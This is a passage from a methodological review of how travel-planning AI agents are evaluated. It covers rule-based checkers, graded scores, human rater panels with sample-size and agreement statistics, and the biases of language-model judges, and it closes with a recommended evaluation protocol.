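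Qi and colleagues found this kind of mistake in their own benchmark, which had listed 19 pairs of traveller types as incompatible. When they audited the list, they found that thousands of hotels and other services in their database suited both types in each pair, and that several pairs rested on stereotypes about age or disability. They dropped the list and kept only logical conflicts, such as a solo traveller in a party of four.

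They also defend strict rules by pointing out that each task comes with a reference answer that people have checked and that gets full marks. They therefore attribute any lower score to the agent, not to an overly strict scorer. The reference answers prove that an agent can satisfy all the rules at once, but not that every good plan would satisfy them. For example, a Lisbon plan with three different cafés would show that an agent can follow the rule against repeats, but Ana would still prefer Plan Q.

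### Graded scores

Partial credit can make a rule less strict. In *TripCraft*, Chaudhuri and colleagues added five graded scores to the pass-or-fail constraints, covering mealtimes, the length and number of visits, access to public transport, the order of activities and the match with the user's persona.

The transport score is the easiest to work through. For a place *d* kilometres from the nearest stop or station, up to a limit of 5 km, the formula is:

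score = 1 − 0.5 × (*d* ÷ 5)

A museum 0.5 km from a stop scores 0.95, a park 1 km away scores 0.90 and a beach 2.5 km away scores 0.75. The plan's score is their average, 0.87. At 5 km the score is 0.5, and beyond that it falls exponentially. The formula gives the decay rate as 0.0002 without a unit, so anyone reusing it would have to decide which unit to use. A place 10 km away scores 0.18 if the distance is in metres and 0.50 if it is in kilometres.

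Graded scores can distinguish between plans that get the same results on pass-or-fail rules. Chaudhuri and colleagues give an example of two plans that each met 77.8% of commonsense constraints and failed overall, but scored 0.78 and 0.62 on mealtimes. A developer could use that difference to see whether an agent is improving.

However, a smooth formula can still measure the wrong thing. The transport score uses the distance from each place to its nearest stop, not the distance between places, so a plan that crosses the city six times a day can score close to 1 if every place is beside a metro station. The order score compares the plan with the sequence in a student's reference plan, so a good day arranged differently gets a lower score.

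A more basic problem is that the persona score compares the wording of the persona with the *names* of the places in the plan, using a language model that represents both as lists of numbers. The small model Phi-4-mini-Instruct scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on this measure, at 0.52 to 0.53 against 0.46 to 0.51. It seems more likely that place names are a poor guide to fit than that the smaller model's plans suited users better.

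The targets are also fixed in advance. Chaudhuri and colleagues took the ideal mealtimes from the students' plans, which put breakfast at 9:30 am, lunch at 2:40 pm and dinner at 8:45 pm. An agent that agrees to a user's request to eat at half past six loses marks. When the researchers put the targets in the prompt, GPT-4o's mealtime score on seven-day trips rose from 0.61 to 0.80, but its final pass rate on three-day trips fell from 3.5% to 1.7%.

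### Preference rules and changing constraints

ChinaTravel is designed to check requests that people wrote freely, which a fixed list of constraints can't cover. According to Zhang, Ye and colleagues, it uses a small formal language in which annotators can express almost any requirement as code. It also separates requirements, which a plan either meets or doesn't, from preferences, which are numbers to raise or lower, such as the number of attractions visited.

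This suits Ben well, because he wants as many stops as possible and a program can count them. It also lets two valid plans get different scores. But an annotator still has to choose the number that stands for each preference, and for wishes such as "kid-friendly" or "local dishes" it isn't obvious what to count. The human-written requests seem harder for agents as well. The method in *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* passed 85.0% of ChinaTravel's easy requests and 68.8% of those at its "human" level.

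Flex-TravelPlanner (2025) addresses a different weakness, the failure to account for travellers who change their minds and care about some wishes more than others. *TravelEval* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a test of reasoning over several turns, with constraints that change and have different priorities. If Ana had ranked the cruise above the budget, an evaluator could excuse her €12 overrun. But if a designer invents the ranking, the evaluation will again measure how well a plan fits the designer's idea of a traveller.

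### Simulating the whole trip

Chen, Hu and colleagues developed *TravelEval* because checking each day on its own misses problems that carry over from one day to the next. A hotel on the edge of town, for instance, lengthens the following morning's journey. Their program steps through the entire trip with road distances from a mapping service and an estimate of queues. It calculates each queue by multiplying a typical wait for that kind of attraction by one factor for the date and another for the time of day. From this simulation and the plan itself, it computes 22 measures in six dimensions:

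| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Real attractions, correct sums, opening hours and possible connections |
| Compliance | Budget, dates, party size, stated preferences and recommended visit lengths |
| Temporality | Share of the time that goes on visits, not on queues and travel |
| Spatiality | Detours from the shortest route, and grouping of nearby places on the same day |
| Economy | Value of the experience for the money, and how the spending divides |
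| Utility | Variety, suitable pace, time at highly rated places and match with preferences |

The test covered seven language models, several prompting methods and 1,150 requests about ten Chinese cities. Every combination of model and prompting method met the budget in fewer than 40% of its plans. The rate was 31.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model overall, and 38.3% for GPT-4o when asked directly. More elaborate prompting didn't consistently help, but letting an agent use tools did. Claude Code met the budget in 57% of cases, although only 28% on the hardest requests. These models are no longer the strongest, so the figures are better evidence of what the method can detect than of how well current agents perform.

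The researchers coded two planners by hand. One could moderately exceed the budget to give travellers more of what they wanted, while the other treated the budget and opening hours as strict limits. The strict planner stayed within budget in 92.2% of plans, compared with 62.7% for the flexible one, and used time better, but the flexible planner scored higher on utility. Which planner is better depends on the traveller, and an average across the six dimensions would hide this trade-off.

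Simulation would catch the cross-city detours that TravelPlanner ignores, but it also depends on decisions made beforehand. Chen, Hu and colleagues judge pace against the median number of attractions per day in online travel diaries for four styles of trip, so Ana would have to fit one of those styles. The time measures count only hours at attractions, so a long breakfast at her café would probably count as wasted time.

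### What a program should check

Despite these faults, constraints have several advantages over other evaluators. They are inexpensive to check and give repeatable results. Confident or charming prose also doesn't affect the result, provided that the plan is in a structured form or the extraction step is accurate.

Constraints are especially good at catching invented places. In TravelPlanner's two-stage mode, roughly two-thirds of GPT-4-Turbo's test plans contained something that wasn't in the database. *TripTailor*'s results suggest that a reader could easily miss such errors. Of all the systems tested, o1-mini won most often with the LLM judges, yet 22% of its plans failed the sandbox check. Some of these plans included fictitious details, but more mixed up real ones, such as by listing a restaurant as an attraction.

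A program can also recognise when no acceptable plan exists. Qi and colleagues included 267 impossible requests among their 800 tasks. An agent gets credit on these for refusing and correctly naming the obstacle, such as the route or the budget. A judge who only compares two plans might choose the more attractive one even when neither is possible.

Agents also fail to satisfy some sets of rules reliably. On the 533 solvable tasks in the same benchmark, GPT-5.6 satisfied all nine groups of constraints 46.2% of the time, and the median for the 15 models tested was 6.6%. GPT-5.6 did worst on unstated needs, which it met in 46.3% of the tasks that had them, compared with at least 86.7% for every other group. The benchmark defines these needs as a list of facilities for each of 13 traveller types, so the low score shows that the model often failed to provide what the designers expected such travellers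 to need. This may differ from what a particular traveller would miss if it were left out.

The safest pass-or-fail checks are on facts that don't depend on the traveller, such as whether a hotel exists, a museum is open or a train connection is possible. Budgets and other personal limits should be pass-or-fail only if the traveller has said they are firm. A program can measure pace, variety and repetition, but it should report them as counts. Someone who knows the traveller can then decide whether seven stops a day, or three breakfasts at one café, is a fault.

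## Asking people to score plans

Several research teams have asked people, instead of programs, to score whole plans. The scores can mislead if they cover too few trips, or if the raters don't know what the traveller wants. Scoring more trips helps only with the first problem.

### TravelAgent's twenty trips

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *TravelAgent*, compared their planning assistant with a GPT-4 agent on 20 trips. Human users entered 20 prepared forms into both systems, followed the planning process online and marked the results from 1 to 10:

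| Criterion | TravelAgent | GPT-4 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality | 9.56 | 8.16 |
| Comprehensiveness | 8.87 | 6.25 |
| Personalisation | 8.44 | 4.31 |

An appendix gives raters nine questions to consider on rationality, seven on comprehensiveness and four on personalisation. But Chen, Ge and colleagues do not report how many people rated the plans, how much their scores varied, or how closely people who scored the same trip agreed.

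The missing spread probably doesn't matter much for personalisation, because the gap of 4.13 points is so large. Even if the gap varied from trip to trip with a standard deviation of 3 points, which would be a lot on this scale, the standard error (the typical error in the average) would be 3 ÷ √20, or 0.67 points. The 95% interval for the gap would then run from about 2.7 to 5.5, so the choice of trips is unlikely to explain the result.

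The number of raters matters more than the number of trips. If one person marked all 20 trips, the scores reflect only that person's opinion, and adding trips would not change that. The raters also probably knew which system they were marking, because TravelAgent has its own interface, where users like or skip suggested attractions.

It is also unclear whose preferences the personalisation score reflects, because the forms describe invented travellers. One of them, Amy, is going from New York to Los Angeles with a five-year-old and wants Italian food. Each form gives a route, dates, party size and preferred cuisine, but no other tastes. The raters still had to judge whether a plan took account of the traveller's finances and whether its intensity suited the traveller's habits. A score of 8.44 could therefore reflect the habits they imagined for Amy, their own habits, or their impression of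 which system was more attentive.

### How many comparisons are enough

Sampling error is easier to work out when raters choose between two plans. Suppose they prefer one agent's plan on 12 of 20 trips. The agent's win rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 39% to 78%, so on other trips it might win less than half the time or as much as three-quarters of the time. With 120 wins in 200 trips, the interval narrows to between 53% and 67%, which rules out an even split.

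An evaluator can estimate the number of comparisons before collecting any. The usual target is 80% power, which means that if the difference is real, four studies in five would detect it at the 5% significance level. For a true win rate *p*, the number needed is about:

n = ((0.98 + 0.84 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*))) ÷ (*p* − 0.5))²

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
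| 55% | 780 |

If an agent's win rate is half as far above 50%, detecting its lead takes roughly four times as many comparisons. A study of 20 trips can therefore detect only a very large lead, but current agents may well be close to one another.

In a large study by Dev and colleagues, two of the five planning algorithms won 56.6% and 56.4% of about 1,000 comparisons each, with intervals of about three points either side. These results show that both win more than half the time against the other algorithms, but the intervals are far too wide to show which of the two is better.

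A small study can also make different agents look equal. In *TripScore*, travel experts compared plans by GPT-5.4 with plans by a much smaller open model that the researchers had trained for the task. On pairs where the experts were unanimous, they preferred GPT-5.4's plan 47.7% of the time, which was not significantly different from an even split (p = 0.628). The researchers rightly warn that this doesn't establish that the models are equivalent, although they conclude that the small model "matches" GPT-5.4. With 150 such pairs, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from 40% to 56%. To claim that two agents are equally good, an evaluator needs an interval narrow enough to exclude any difference that would matter to users.

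### Agreement beyond chance

*TripScore* also has the most carefully described panel of raters in this field. The researchers recruited 203 travel specialists who design clients' trips for a living. They confirmed each person's employment with partner travel agencies, required at least two years' experience and paid professional rates.

Three language models wrote plans for 3,000 requests, and the researchers discarded every plan that broke a rule on format or common sense, which left 1,468 pairs of plans. For each pair, three specialists who knew the destination independently chose plan A, plan B, or neither if both were unsatisfactory, and gave their reasons. The specialists averaged about 22 judgments each.

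Any two specialists who judged the same pair gave the same answer 71.7% of the time. The researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects this figure for chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater gives each answer. The panel's kappa of 0.54 implies chance agreement of about 38%, slightly more than the 33% expected if all three answers were equally common. The specialists' agreement was therefore a little over halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.50.

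Correcting for chance agreement lets us compare panels that had different numbers of options. The two annotators for Dev and colleagues agreed on 78% of their 50 shared pairs, compared with 71.7% for the specialists, but they had only two options, and their kappa of 0.56 was almost the same as the specialists'. With only 50 pairs, the 95% interval for the 78% runs from about 65% to 87%.

Kappa can also be low even when raters agree most of the time. If two raters each call 90% of plans good, they would be expected to agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.17. An evaluator should therefore report raw agreement and how often raters gave each answer alongside kappa.

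All three specialists agreed on 59.0% of the pairs. They were professionals judging places they knew, and the researchers had already removed the plans that were easiest to reject. Their disagreement limits how accurate any evaluator can appear when tested against the panel's verdicts.

Three ratings of one pair contain less information about an agent's win rate than three ratings of different pairs. If ratings of the same pair have a correlation of ρ, then *m* of them contain as much information as *m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ) independent ratings. At a correlation of 0.5, roughly the level of this panel, three ratings are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones. An evaluator who only wants to know which agent wins more often should therefore spend the money on new trips rather than on more raters. Dev and colleagues did this by giving each pair to one annotator, and measured agreement separately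 on the 50 shared pairs.

However, using too few raters creates another problem, because raters have habits. A rater who always favours the busier plan, for instance, will bias the result the same way on every trip. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) estimated how many raters per item a reliable comparison needs. When the analysis accounted for how raters behave across items, the best number rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. The datasets don't concern travel, so the exact numbers may not transfer, but 780 comparisons by four people would be less informative than the formula suggests.

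### Strangers still have to guess

These calculations don't account for the raters' limited knowledge of the client. The specialists in *TripScore* could read a client's request but couldn't ask the client questions. Increasing their number from 203 to 2,000 wouldn't reveal that Ana likes returning to the same café if she left that out of her request.

The best direct test of such guesses is the crowd experiment by Dong and colleagues, in which strangers read survey respondents' profiles and guessed their answers. The researchers recruited 30 people in the United States, balanced by gender and political affiliation, who all had a strong record on earlier crowd tasks. The profiles were fairly detailed and included age, education, religion, income, party and ideology.

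Individual raters were right 59.6% of the time, and majorities of three were right 63% of the time, with an interval of about 58% to 69%. GPT-4 did about as well with the same profiles. The raters also stated how certain they were, and even confident strangers were often wrong. On the 42 items where the majority was most confident, it was right 30 times (71%).

Adding raters helps less than simple probability suggests, because people who read the same profile don't make independent mistakes. If they did, three people who are each right 59.6% of the time would reach a correct majority 64% of the time, which is close to the observed figure, and 101 people would do so about 97% of the time. But two raters in the experiment agreed on about 60% of items, whereas independent raters with their accuracy would have agreed on about 52%. Part of the excess may come from items that were easy for everyone,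 and part from shared assumptions about, say, religious people with low incomes. On items where those assumptions are wrong, extra raters make the wrong answer look more certain.

Suppose a hundred strangers learn that Ana is 34, likes museums and has a moderate budget. They might choose Plan P for her by 80 votes to 20, because it has more museums and no repeated café. Even if Ana prefers Plan Q, the vote would still be a precise estimate of what strangers think she wants.

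Recent work on personalisation still commonly uses third-person panels. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) had nine computer science students choose the more personalised and useful of two replies to somebody else's query, and used the majority choice to validate an LLM judge. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two raters read each of 175 pairs of conversations and chose the system that they thought the user would find more satisfying. They chose "about the same" in 22% of ratings. When neither chose a tie, they agreed 65.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30. Comparing the raters with each other can't show whether either predicted the user's satisfaction correctly.

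A few newer studies collect ratings from both users and outsiders. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) reports users' ratings of their own conversations alongside ratings from three outsiders, who answered the same questions as if they were the user. This is a good design for plans too, because it measures the error in outsiders' ratings, which normally can't be seen when only outsiders rate.

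That error can be large. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), participants in customer-service conversations reported their own emotions, and three outsiders labelled the same messages. Agreement between the participants and each outsider averaged only 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. Some people who reported annoyance, for example, seemed neutral to the outsiders. Emotions are probably harder to label than preferences between plans, so we can't use this figure to estimate how much outsiders would miss about travel.

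There is little evidence from travellers rating plans for their own trips. *AlterAtlas* (2026), a system that checks plans by simulating a traveller's experience, had 11 people in its user study, some of whom used a trip they expected to take soon. Those participants know far more about their own wishes than any specialist, but the sample is small. If 8 of 11 people preferred one plan, the 95% interval for its win rate would run from 43% to 90%. A good test of personalisation needs a large panel of travellers rating their own plans, but the large panels in travel research so far have rated plans meant for other people.

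### What an average hides

Even first-person judgments can mislead if an evaluator pools them. Suppose 60% of travellers with the same request prefer Plan P, as Ben does, and 40% prefer Plan Q, as Ana does. Plan P wins overall, but an agent that gives it to everyone gives 40% of them the plan they like less.

A majority vote makes the 40% even harder to see. If an evaluator draws three travellers at random, Plan P will win the vote 65% of the time. With 101 travellers, it will win about 98% of the time. The larger panel identifies the more popular plan more reliably, but a developer could easily take the 98% to mean that nearly all travellers approve of Plan P.

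Using the majority's choice as the correct answer for everyone is worse, because it penalises personalisation. An agent that always offers Plan P would score 100%, while one that gives every traveller the plan they prefer, such as P for Ben and Q for Ana, would score 60%.

Averaging marks can produce a different winner from a pairwise vote. Say the 60% give Plan P a 5 and the others give it a 2, for an average of 3.8. A third plan that everybody rates 4 has the higher average, although Plan P would beat it 60 to 40 in a vote. Both methods are reasonable, but here voting picks the plan that a majority is enthusiastic about, while averaging picks one that nobody minds. An evaluator who reports only the winner has made that choice for the travellers.

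Screening raters for agreement can remove minority tastes before anyone averages the ratings. Zhang, Liu and August tested seven annotators by asking them whether a fact about a user was relevant to a prompt. They dropped two whose answers were far from the others', then kept three whose pairwise kappas were between 0.4 and 0.6. The same three people later rated the personalised chatbot answers. This screening is sensible when a question has a right answer and some raters are careless, but on a question of taste it could exclude someone for having unusual preferences. Zhang, Liu and August list as a limitation that combining ratings "collapses meaningful variation across individual annotators".

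The expert comparison with GPT-5.4 in *TripScore* has a related weakness. *TripScore* kept only unanimous verdicts, which reduced noise but also removed the pairs on which reasonable people differed, where personalisation matters most.

An evaluator can separate taste from carelessness by showing people the same pair again after about a week. If Ana chooses Q both times and Ben chooses P both times, their disagreement is about taste. If both switch, at least some of it is noise. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) calculates a separate ranking of language models from each user's votes, then compares it with the overall ranking. This preserves individual taste but needs many votes per person, because a ranking based on only 20 choices has wide uncertainty intervals.

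### What a small panel does well

Small panels are weak at measurement but much better at finding faults, especially faults that nobody thought to write a rule for.

Komoravolu and Mrini (2025), in *Agent-Testing Agent*, had ten professional annotators test a travel-planning agent. Each annotator invented three travellers with different attitudes and goals, discussed a trip to New York with the agent as each traveller, then scored the agent and wrote notes. Seven annotators reported that the agent lost track of earlier information or contradicted itself, five found problems with how it handled constraints, and five objected to its tone. An automated tester built from language models also found problems with memory and constraints, but none with tone.

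Thirty conversations can be enough to find a common fault. If a fault affects one conversation in ten, the chance that it appears at least once in 30 is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. But 30 conversations are too few to determine whether a new version of the agent has reduced the fault from 10% to 7%.

Experts can also explain their verdicts. Suppose two specialists give the same Lisbon plan a low score, one because the route climbs the same hill twice and the other because dinner is too late. A developer would have two different problems to fix, which the scores alone would not show. The reasons that specialists gave in *TripScore* could also help show whether a split vote came from different tastes or from something one of them overlooked.

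Experts may notice problems that the user can't. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compares 94 ordinary adults' judgments of emotional-support replies with those of clinically trained experts. Similarly, Ana, a first-time visitor to Lisbon, knows whether she wants to spend a morning at a viewpoint, but a local guide is more likely to know that the tram there is usually full by ten. Experts are therefore well placed to judge a plan's general quality, and travellers to judge whether it suits them.

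Small panels can also be slow and miss problems. In Komoravolu and Mrini's study, the annotators took ten days, including scheduling, while the automated tester took 20 to 30 minutes. Because each annotator explored different problems, they missed some that the automated tester examined systematically, such as contradictory requests. A developer could reasonably run the automated test after every change and bring in experts before a major release.

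### A workable protocol

A study of personalised plans can combine these strengths at moderate cost. The design below is for an evaluator who has already recruited people with an upcoming trip and recorded their wishes.

1. **Remove impossible plans.** A program checks facts such as opening hours and connections, so that raters spend their time on quality and fit.
2. **Look for unforeseen faults.** Five to ten experts read a varied sample of plans and write down what is wrong with them. The evaluator turns recurring factual faults into new checks and leaves matters of taste to the travellers.
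3. **Let travellers judge plans for their own trips.** Each person sees two plans in the same format, with the agents' names hidden and the order random. Dev and colleagues took these precautions, and the plan shown first won 50.9% of the time, so its position made no detectable difference.
4. **Ask for a choice, a mark and a reason.** The choice should include "no preference" and "neither is good enough". The mark needs a description for each level. In the scale used by Komoravolu and Mrini, for example, "good" means that the agent missed only minor preferences, and the top mark can also go to an agent that clearly explains why it can't meet a requirement.
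5. **Set the sample size from the smallest difference that matters.** About 200 travellers with one comparison each can detect a 60% win rate. If the budget allows only 20, the study can look for faults but shouldn't rank agents that are close.
6. **Repeat some comparisons.** Around 40 travellers judge the same pair again a week later. Their consistency shows how much of the disagreement between people could be noise.
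7. **Test whether strangers could do the job.** Three outsiders judge at least 100 of the same pairs from the travellers' written wishes, and the evaluator counts how often they pick the plan the traveller chose. *AltRA-Test* (2026) recommends at least 100 items for the similar task of comparing LLM judges with human raters. If the outsiders do little better than chance, the written wishes are too thin for a third-person panel.
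8. **Publish the distribution.** The results should include the number of trips and raters, an interval for each win rate, and the share of travellers who found neither plan good enough. Where travellers with similar requests split 60 to 40, the evaluator should report the split and check whether each agent gave the 40% a plan they liked.

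## Asking a language model to judge plans

Recruiting 200 travellers takes weeks, and each can judge only a few plans. A language model can compare thousands of plans in a day, so many developers use one as the judge. But an LLM judge is still a third party that infers the traveller's opinion from what the evaluator puts in the prompt. It also has biases, some of them unrelated to travel.

### One comparison, step by step

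Shen and colleagues published the full prompt for their judges, which makes *TripTailor* a good worked case. The judge receives the user's request and two itineraries, labelled Plan A and Plan B. One comes from the agent and the other is the human-made reference plan, but the prompt doesn't identify which is which. The judge has to consider the experiences on offer, the pace, the food, the accommodation, the transport and the total budget. It writes an analysis of both plans, then gives each a mark from 1 to 5:

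| Mark | What the plan does |
|---|---|
| 5 (excellent) | Matches every preference, exceeds expectations and offers unique experiences |
| 4 (good) | Meets most of the user's needs, with small gaps |
| 3 (average) | Meets some preferences but misses important ones and feels generic |
| 2 (poor) | Mostly fails to match the stated preferences |
| 1 (very poor) | Ignores the request |

This scale combines fit to the user with general quality. Suppose Plan Q gives Ana everything she asked for, including breakfast at the same café, but is otherwise unremarkable. Two careful judges who agree on this could still give different scores, one a 5 because the plan matches all her preferences and the other a 4 because it is hardly unique.

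The budget instruction also suits travellers with flexible budgets. It tells the judge to view slightly higher costs favourably when they pay for premium experiences, and to mark down strict cost-cutting that sacrifices them. This helps Ana, who would happily pay €12 over her limit for a river cruise, but not a traveller with exactly €600 in the bank.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both act as judges, and the two plans swap positions to offset any preference for the plan in a particular place. The evaluator then averages the marks. Here is an invented example for a trip to Lisbon:

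| Judge | Plan shown first | Agent's plan | Reference plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Agent's | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | Reference | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Agent's | 5 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Reference | 4 | 4 |
| Average | | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Both judges gave the agent's plan one mark more when it came first. Swapping the order cancelled this out and left the two plans tied, but Shen and colleagues don't state how they count ties. The name "surpassing rate" suggests that a tie counts against the agent. Ties could be common on a five-point scale, so the rule might noticeably change the share of agent plans that reach human level.

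Showing the judge a reference plan gives it something concrete to compare the agent's plan with. However, the agent's score may then depend partly on the quality of the reference. The same plan could get a 4 beside a dull reference and a 3 beside an excellent one, so comparing scores across requests is risky.

*LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* has GPT-4o compare itineraries with the user's request and profile and rate their personalisation, also from 1 to 5. The prompt tells GPT-4o to act as a neutral judge and not to play the traveller. Itineraries averaged 40% when written from the request alone and 87% when written from both the request and the profile.

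The judge's score is a useful check that the planner used the profile. But the judge looked for the same facts the planner had been given, so a plan could score well by including an item for each line of the profile. The score doesn't measure whether the traveller would have preferred the plan.

### Scores, choices and ties

The best evidence on how to ask a model to judge plans comes from *TripScore*, which tested five recent models against the verdicts of its panel of travel specialists. In the pairwise test, the model first rejected any plan that broke a firm requirement, then compared the plans on quality and preferences, and had to answer A or B. In the pointwise test, it scored each plan from 0 to 100, and the plan with the higher score won.

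The researchers report pointwise accuracy twice, once with the judge's ties counted as errors and once without them. From the two figures we can work out how often each judge tied, and how accurate it would have been if a coin had settled the ties:

| Judge | Pairwise accuracy | Pointwise, ties as errors | Share of ties | Pointwise, ties settled by coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 54.5% | 47.4% | 17% | 55.9% |
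| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.8% | 43.2% | 30% | 58.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.1% | 51.2% | 16% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.2% | 51.6% | 15% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.5% | 51.4% | 6% | 54.3% |

Pointwise and pairwise judging come within about 1.5 points of each other for every model when a coin flip settles ties. Counting ties as errors makes pointwise judging look much worse than pairwise, and makes Claude Opus 4.6 look like the worst judge because it gave equal marks more often than the other models. When Claude did prefer a plan, it agreed with the specialists 62% of the time, the highest rate of the five models.

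None of these judges is very accurate, since guessing would score 50%. The sample is also small. Nearly all the percentages exactly match fractions of 213 pairs, and with that many pairs the 95% interval would be about 53% to 67% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 48% to 61% for GPT-5.4. The test therefore can't show which model judges best, or even that GPT-5.4 does better than guessing. *TripScore*'s own formula, which combines rules with a few LLM ratings, agreed with the specialists 61.2% of the time when it used Gemini 3.1 Pro, only one point more than asking the same model to choose.

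A developer who relied on these judges to choose between two feasible plans would have gone against the specialists' majority about two times in five. The task was hard, because the obviously bad plans had already been removed and the specialists themselves often disagreed. Newer models may do better.

Pointwise marking takes fewer calls to the judge, which is a reason to prefer it. Rating 18 agents' plans for one request takes 18 calls, while comparing every pair takes 153, or 306 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Pairwise comparison makes more sense when only two agents matter, such as the old and new versions of a product. With either method, the judge should be allowed to call a tie, and the evaluator should count each tie as half a win for each side and publish the share of ties. Otherwise, win rates from a judge that ties on 30% of pairs can't be compared with those from a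 judge that ties on 6%.

### Five biases and how to test for them

Much of the early research on biases in LLM judges dates from 2023, and the models have changed a great deal since. Evaluators should therefore test the judge they use on plans like those it will mark.

**Position.** A model reads the plans in sequence and can judge the same plan differently depending on where it appears. Evaluators can test for this by running each pair in both orders. Suppose the judge reverses its verdict on 50 of 200 pairs. If it chose whichever plan came first in 40 of those 50, it favours the first position, whereas a 25 to 25 split suggests that it is inconsistent but favours neither position. Averaging the two orders removes the favouritism from the win rate, but the verdicts on those 50 pairs still don't help show which plan is better. Shen and colleagues averaged the two orders in 2025 but didn't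 report how often their judges reversed, so we can't tell how many of the verdicts depended on the order.

**Length.** A longer plan gives the judge more text to match against the request, and if the rubric rewards "depth", the judge may count description as substance. The evaluator can test for this by adding a paragraph on the history of each church in a plan without changing the trip. If the score rises, the judge is rewarding the extra text. The simplest remedy is to put both plans into the same table format, listing times, places, transport and prices, before judging. *TripTailor* is exposed to this bias because its rubric penalises plans that lack depth and its judges read the full text. Shen and colleagues corrected for order but not for length, and they don't report how long the plans were.

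**Polished style.** A judge may take good writing as a sign of good planning, because the two often go together in the text that models learn from. One test is to write the same itinerary twice, once as plain notes and once like a brochure, and check that both get the same mark. Putting plans in the common table also helps. *TripTailor* used a language model to rewrite the human-made itineraries as readable narratives, which removed one obvious difference between them and the agents' plans. *TripScore*'s pairwise prompt instead instructs an undecided judge to pick the clearer and more executable plan. Clarity is useful to a traveller, but this instruction can let it decide which trip is rated better.

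Anyone who reads only a language model judge's score can badly overestimate an agent, as a 2026 result from *GroupTravelBench* shows. The judge marked whole conversations between an agent and a simulated group on five qualities, including how well the agent interacted and handled conflicts. GPT-5.1 received 85.2 out of 100, the second-highest score of the nine models. Yet only 1% of its plans passed all the feasibility checks, and it came fifth on how well the plans satisfied the group. The high score is not simply an error, because the judge had instructions to leave such checks to a program.

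**Preference for its own outputs.** A judge may favour plans that resemble what it would have written, both in the sights they include and in how they describe them. The *TripScore* results are consistent with this. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had each written one of the plans in about four-fifths of the pairs in the full collection, and they agreed with the specialists least often in the pairwise test. The Gemini and Claude models, which had written none of the plans, agreed more often. However, the differences are within the margin of error, and the Gemini and Claude models may simply be better judges. The researchers could test for this preference by comparing each judge's accuracy on pairs that include its own plan with its accuracy on the rest.

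*TripTailor* used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to judge their own plans. Averaging the two judges' results reduces any favouritism but doesn't remove it, so it is better to use judges from model families that aren't competing. Any favouritism would have helped the agents against the human-made plans, so it can't explain why the agents did so badly.

Asking a judge to check its own work is also a weak safeguard. In *GroupTravelBench*, Gemini 3 Flash reviewed the reasoning behind its own verdicts and gave full marks in 98.4% of 15,596 cases. The reasoning may have been sound, but the model would also have given high marks if it had failed to notice its own errors.

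Small changes to a rubric's wording can change the criteria a model applies, particularly when a word such as "relaxed" or "early" has no agreed threshold. In a 2026 check of the simulated travellers in *Trip+*, reviewers found that one judge had treated an activity at 9:02 am as an early start and given it 2 out of 5 for schedule comfort. The evaluator can write three versions of the rubric with the same intended meaning and see whether the ranking of agents changes. If it does, the rubric's score levels need observable descriptions, such as "leaves the hotel before 8 am". Setting the model's temperature to zero doesn't solve this, because it makes the answers nearly repeatable without correcting how the model interprets "early".

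### Why one person's taste is harder to judge

Even without these biases, a judge would need to know what the traveller likes. In 2024, Dong and colleagues tested whether a judge could infer a person's preferences from a profile, using data in which real people had recorded their own preferences or opinions. The judge read facts such as age, education, religion and country, then guessed which of two answers the person had chosen or written.

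GPT-4 was right 72.8% of the time on PRISM, a collection of ratings that people from 75 countries gave to chatbot answers. It was right 63.5% of the time on OpinionQA, which contains answers to American opinion surveys, and 59.1% of the time when it had to pick which of two essays about distressing news articles a person had written. Random guessing would score 50% on all three.

The judge did far better, at 94.6%, on a set of Reddit-style posts written to reveal facts about the author. Dong and colleagues argue that this task hardly counts as personalisation. If a profile mentions a love of the outdoors, and one answer is about hiking and the other about watching films indoors, the judge only has to match the text. Many travel benchmarks are similar, in that a designer writes "likes museums" in the profile and the judge looks for museums in the plan. A high score on such a benchmark may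 not carry over to users whose profiles leave out the preference that matters.

This is persona sparsity, which Dong and colleagues blame for much of the judge's poor accuracy. Even a long profile can have this problem. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, reveals little about what they like to drink. A page about Ana's age, job and income might not suggest that she wants to return to the same café.

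Comparing the judge's accuracy with and without the profile shows how much the profile contributes. On PRISM, accuracy fell only from 72.8% to 68.5% when the judge had no profile. (The paper's caption attributes this test to the model Command R+, although the figures with a profile match those for GPT-4.) Guessing would score 50%, so the judge gained 18.5 of its 22.8 points over guessing without knowing anything about the user. The judge was mostly recognising answers that nearly anyone would prefer. On OpinionQA, the profile raised accuracy from 57.5% to 63.5%.

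A judge can be right fairly often just by picking the more popular plan for every user. An evaluator who wants to measure how well plans fit the user should therefore report both the judge's total accuracy and how much the user's profile adds to it.

### The price of trusting confident verdicts

Dong and colleagues' remedy was to ask the judge how certain it was, from 1 to 100, with a description of how much evidence each range of 20 points required. They then kept only the verdicts with a certainty above a threshold of about 80. For GPT-4, the results were:

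| Data | Confident verdicts | Accuracy when confident | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 12% | 91% | 70% |
| OpinionQA | 16% | 80% | 60% |
| Essays | 1% | 4 out of 4 | 59% |

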